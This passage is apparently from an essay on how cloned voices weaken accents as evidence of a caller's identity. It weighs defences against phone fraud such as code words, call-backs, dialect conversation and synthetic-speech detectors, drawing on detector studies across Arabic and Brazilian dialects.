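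Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that fakes reduce information in this sense. Their example is a video of a politician committing a crime, which has a 0.9 chance of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 afterwards, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1. They deny that such losses amount to a serious threat, for two main reasons.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga argue that photography has versions of the mechanisms that keep signals honest in nature. Sender and receiver often want the same thing, some signals are physically hard to fake, others burden a faker more than an honest sender, and groups punish cheats. These mechanisms work less well for accents on the telephone, because a thief and his victim don't want the same thing and punishment rarely reaches a caller in another country. The argument also relied on convincing deepfakes being hard to make.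 In 2022 they took skill, time and a good deal of footage, but cloning a voice now takes a few seconds of audio.

Their other reason holds up better. A signal is still worth acting on if doing so brings more benefit than harm on average. Bees can go on visiting flowers even when most are fakes without pollen, if a wasted visit does little harm and missing a real flower means losing a lot of food. If the fakes eat bees, a few are enough to make visiting flowers a mistake.

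At odds of 6 to 1 that the caller is genuine, believing him is the better bet if she would lose less than six times as much by being fooled as by turning away a genuine local. At the old odds of 180 to 1, the limit was 180 times as much. With the software in circulation, she can still sensibly agree to take in a parcel for a man who sounds like a neighbour, but she can't sensibly read him the code from her bank, which she might have got away with at the old odds.

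In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) calls the loss that Fallis describes "merely quantitative" and argues that trust in recordings never rested on technology alone. People believe news photographs largely because newsrooms treat doctoring them as unprofessional and punish it. Some voices have similar backing. A local radio station, for example, would face complaints if one of its presenters turned out to be software. An unknown caller has no such backing, so the accent is the listener's only reason to trust the voice.

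### A secret word

Families can agree on a word that a caller must give before anybody sends money. The FBI recommended this in December 2025, and the Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert* calls it a family "safe word". The word only checks the caller's identity. A nephew who speaks through a device could pass, but so could a machine that had been given the word. It also doesn't help against a stranger who claims to be from the bank, because the person who answers has never agreed on a word with him.

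If a genuine nephew remembers the word 80% of the time and an impostor guesses it once in a thousand tries (again invented figures), a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 800, far more than an accent ever gave. But a nephew who has just had an accident may well forget it. If the caller gets the word wrong, odds of 4 to 1 that he is genuine fall only to 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance, which is a reason to check further rather than hang up for good.

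Unlike a shibboleth, a family code word is useless once an impostor has overheard it. NASA Federal Credit Union's *That Voice on the Phone May Not Be Who You Think* tells families to keep theirs off social media. A frightened aunt might also give the word away by asking "Is it Bluebell?" before the caller has said it.

There is evidence that people use code words, though none of the agencies offers a test of how often they stop a fraud. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) interviewed blind and low-vision people about proving who they are. One participant said older people she knew had received fake family emergency calls in cloned voices. Her family then set up code words without guidance from any institution.

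### Calling back on a known number

The NASA Federal Credit Union's main advice is to hang up and call the person on a number the listener already has, then try another relative if there is no answer. This makes the voice almost irrelevant, because a thief who can copy a nephew's voice perfectly still can't answer the nephew's phone. Harris argues more generally that recordings are more believable when they come through a channel the viewer already trusts.

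Calling back establishes who holds the phone or the account, which usually establishes identity. If the caller claims to represent a bank, calling back shows that the listener has reached the bank. It doesn't show whether a human will answer, and the bank may well use an AI voice.

The check fails if the thief controls the number. He may supply it himself or place the call for the victim, as the cash collector in Huangshi did when he rang the "grandson" in front of one of the grandmothers. Looking up a number can also be unsafe. The FBI says the sponsored results above its own complaints website are usually paid for by imitators. It also warned in 2025 that a criminal who talks someone into revealing a two-factor code can take over that person's messaging account. A call back through the app would then reach the criminal.

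Thieves prepare for call-backs by giving a reason the victim can't reach the real person. A caller posing as a nephew may say that his phone is broken or that the police have it, and beg his aunt not to tell his mother. The caller in Hyderabad asked for secrecy, which rules out checking with another relative. That request is good evidence of fraud, since a nephew in real trouble would usually welcome help from anyone.

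None of the official advice includes figures on how many frauds a call-back prevents. The advice rests mainly on the reasoning that stealing a voice and stealing a phone number are separate crimes, so a thief who has done one has usually not done the other.

### Questions about shared experience

If an aunt and her nephew have not agreed on a secret word, she can ask the caller what her nephew broke on his last visit. A right answer is evidence that she is speaking to him, and she can think of the question on the spot.

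Shared family knowledge is weaker evidence than it used to be because so much of family life is now on record. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* described an attack on her boyfriend in which criminals used personal information from data breaches, coordinated phone calls with text messages, and got money out of him through Apple Pay. Knowing a pet's name or an old address proves little when criminals can get this kind of information. A family memory, such as a broken vase, is safer if nobody posted a photograph of it.

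Real relatives also forget things or remember them differently. A nephew who was eight at the time may know nothing about the vase. Asking about something that never happened avoids some of this problem. "How is your hip?" should puzzle a nephew whose hip is fine, while an impostor, human or machine, may play along. Interviews show how leaked data helps attackers, but nobody seems to have measured how often such questions catch them.

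Questions about local life test group membership much as a familiar accent does, but a language model with access to the local newspaper can answer many of them.

### Holding a conversation in the dialect

Speaking the dialect back to the caller tests whether he belongs to the group. He has to produce local words and grammar without a script and respond to a joke or a change of tone, none of which a recorded greeting requires. Nobody has yet shown that software can make the small shifts in speech that people make as a conversation becomes friendlier or more distant.

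There is reasonably good evidence that native speakers are better at detecting imitations. In Dublin and Glasgow, they were better than outsiders at catching people faking the local accent. For synthetic speech, Sun and colleagues report that native listeners did better than non-native ones in a large online game, but that experience of working with computers didn't help. Older players were easier to fool than younger ones, which is a concern because callers posing as grandsons target older people.

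Sun and colleagues also describe an experiment with fake political speeches in which listeners found text-to-speech harder to recognise as fake than a voice actor's impersonation, so a machine can sometimes be a more dangerous impostor than a human mimic. A fluent dialect speaker using voice conversion is probably more dangerous still, because he can hold the conversation himself. Someone from Tyneside will also pass a test of accent whatever his intentions, while genuine members of the community who left as children may fail it.

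### Automatic detectors across accents

A detector is a program that scores a recording only for signs that a machine made the sound, so it passes a local con man using his own voice and flags a nephew who uses a speech device.

Developers usually report an equal error rate. They adjust the program until the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags, and that share is the rate. A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin.

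A 2026 competition on Arabic had one test for dialects and another for noisy or compressed recordings. In *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026) trained 15 detectors, then combined nine for the dialect test and six for the distortion test. The table gives equal error rates for two single detectors, the two combinations and the organisers' baseline.

| Detector | Recordings like its training data | Dialect test | Distortion test |
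|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without added noise | 0.04% | 9.34% | 17.32% |
| Same program, trained with added noise and echo | 0.22% | 3.01% | 1.83% |
| Combination chosen for each test | not given | 1.96% | 1.04% |
| Organisers' baseline | not given | 14.54% | 27.11% |

A detector that was almost perfect on familiar material did much worse on the dialect test. Adding noise to the training data reversed most of the drop, so the drop may have come as much from recording conditions as from the way people spoke. The combinations did well, but they adjust each score by comparing the recording with all the others in the test. A single phone call has no such set to compare with, and Farhadipour and colleagues did not test a version that works on one recording at a time.

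Even an error rate of 1.96% produces many false alarms when synthetic calls are rare. If 10 calls in 1,000 are synthetic, a system with that rate catches all or nearly all of them but also flags about 19 of the 990 human callers, so about two-thirds of the calls it flags come from real people.

Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues (2025), in *ArFake*, tested dialects more directly. They trained a detector on seven Arabic dialects and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each dialect in turn. Accuracy fell from 96.9% when all the dialects appeared in training to between 88.5% (for Palestinian Arabic) and 93.5% when the tested dialect was left out. The synthetic speech that native speakers rated most realistic was also the hardest for most detectors to catch.

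In Brazil, a test with real politicians gave much worse results. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) used parliamentary recordings of 40 deputies, half men and half women, from all five regions of the country. The best of three detectors caught 75% of the fakes but also flagged 42% of the genuine speeches, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The other two flagged over 90% of both real and fake speeches, so a flag from either was almost no evidence. Gris and colleagues found that the type of fake mattered more than who was speaking. This is some reassurance about regional bias, but a false-positive rate as high as 42% leaves little room for differences between groups.

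*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports that its detector is 98.3% accurate, with a negligible difference between speakers from the eastern and western United States. But these groups are so broad that they could hide a large difference between accents, such as those of Boston and rural Georgia. Bias by age is better documented. *SCDF* (2025), which covers five European languages, found that detectors were more likely to miss fakes of older speakers, especially those over 70.

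Altering audio before it reaches a detector also causes detection errors. *AUDDT* (2025), a set of tests for detectors, found that accuracy fell to 8.7% on replay attacks, in which somebody plays audio through a speaker and re-records it. It also links one common training method to false alarms on genuine speech processed by noise-removing software. Many phone and video services use such software, and call-centre software that changes a worker's accent alters the sound much more.

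### Genuine speakers whom nobody believes

A higher standard of proof hurts honest people most. In the table of 1,000 callers, a listener who insists on 95% certainty could once trust a caller on accent alone. With the software in use, the accent makes her only 86% certain, so she turns away 720 genuine locals to stop 120 impostors. Listeners who have come to doubt more voices, as in the experiments already described, are making a similar trade.

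Locals who don't sound local are hurt most. The Philadelphian whose parents came from Cleveland never had the full accent, and neither did many children of emigrants. They faced suspicion before the software existed, and they will face more if listeners decide to trust only a perfect accent. Blind people are also affected. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* pointed out that people who can't use visual checks have few alternatives if voices stop being reliable.

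Programs that judge writing have already made this mistake. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test of seven detectors of AI-written text on English exam essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98% of the essays as synthetic, while the seven rarely misjudged native speakers. The detectors probably treated simple, predictable vocabulary as a sign of machine writing. Turnitin, which sells such a detector, replied that the gap appears only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

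Findings about writing may not apply to speech, and the Arabic and Brazilian results don't show a bias nearly that large. But Gris and colleagues cite an audit that found most of six speech detectors were biased by gender, age and accent. Turnitin's defence is also little reassurance on the telephone, where the listener often has to decide after a sentence or two.

### Reasons to keep listening for the accent

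A wrong accent is still evidence that a caller is an impostor, which is the strongest practical reason to keep listening for one. In the invented figures, it lowers the odds that the caller is genuine from 4 to 1 to evens, even when most impostors have voice-imitation software. The aunt in Newcastle can notice a wrong accent on any call without preparation.

Software also makes accent mistakes that a person would not. Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026), in *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, argue that commercial systems produce a "diluted" accent that belongs to no region, because developers train them on speakers from all over Brazil. They compared 364 real speakers with 57 synthetic voices from eight suppliers, measuring sounds that vary by region, such as the *s* and *r* at the ends of syllables.

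A classifier that used only 46 of these measurements was right 95.7% of the time. A large general-purpose speech model managed 96.8%, and the two together 97.1%, though these differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. The accent classifier thus did nearly as well as a model with over a thousand measurements per voice, and a linguist can inspect the basis for its decisions. But the method needs a lot of speech. Leite and colleagues gave it 50 sentences per speaker, and it improved steadily only after ten. Many scam calls are shorter than that. It would presumably do worse against a system built to speak one dialect, and people who have moved around Brazil may have mixed accents too.

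The weight an accent deserves also depends on what else the listener has noticed. Likelihood ratios for separate clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent both when the caller is genuine and when he isn't. A call-back and an accent are close to independent, so they can reinforce each other. The nephew's familiar timbre and vowels are not independent if one program produced both, so an aunt who thinks "it sounds like him, and it sounds like home" may be counting the same evidence twice.

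Atencia-Linares and Artiga give another reason to expect the cue to last, which is that mimicry works only while others trust the real signal. If predators ignored coral snakes' bands, king snakes would gain nothing from having similar ones, and if people stopped trusting local voices, thieves would have no reason to fake them. In evolution, honest signals and fakes usually end up coexisting. Accents might reach a similar balance, in which listeners trust them for small favours and thieves find them barely worth imitating. That would require imitation by software to remain a little troublesome, because dialects change too slowly to stay ahead of it.

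For now, the sensible response to a wrong accent is to check. Of the 160 callers in the table who lack the accent once impostors have software, 80 are genuine, including some nephews who lost it after years in London. Ringing back delays such a nephew by a minute, whereas hanging up on him could leave him stranded.
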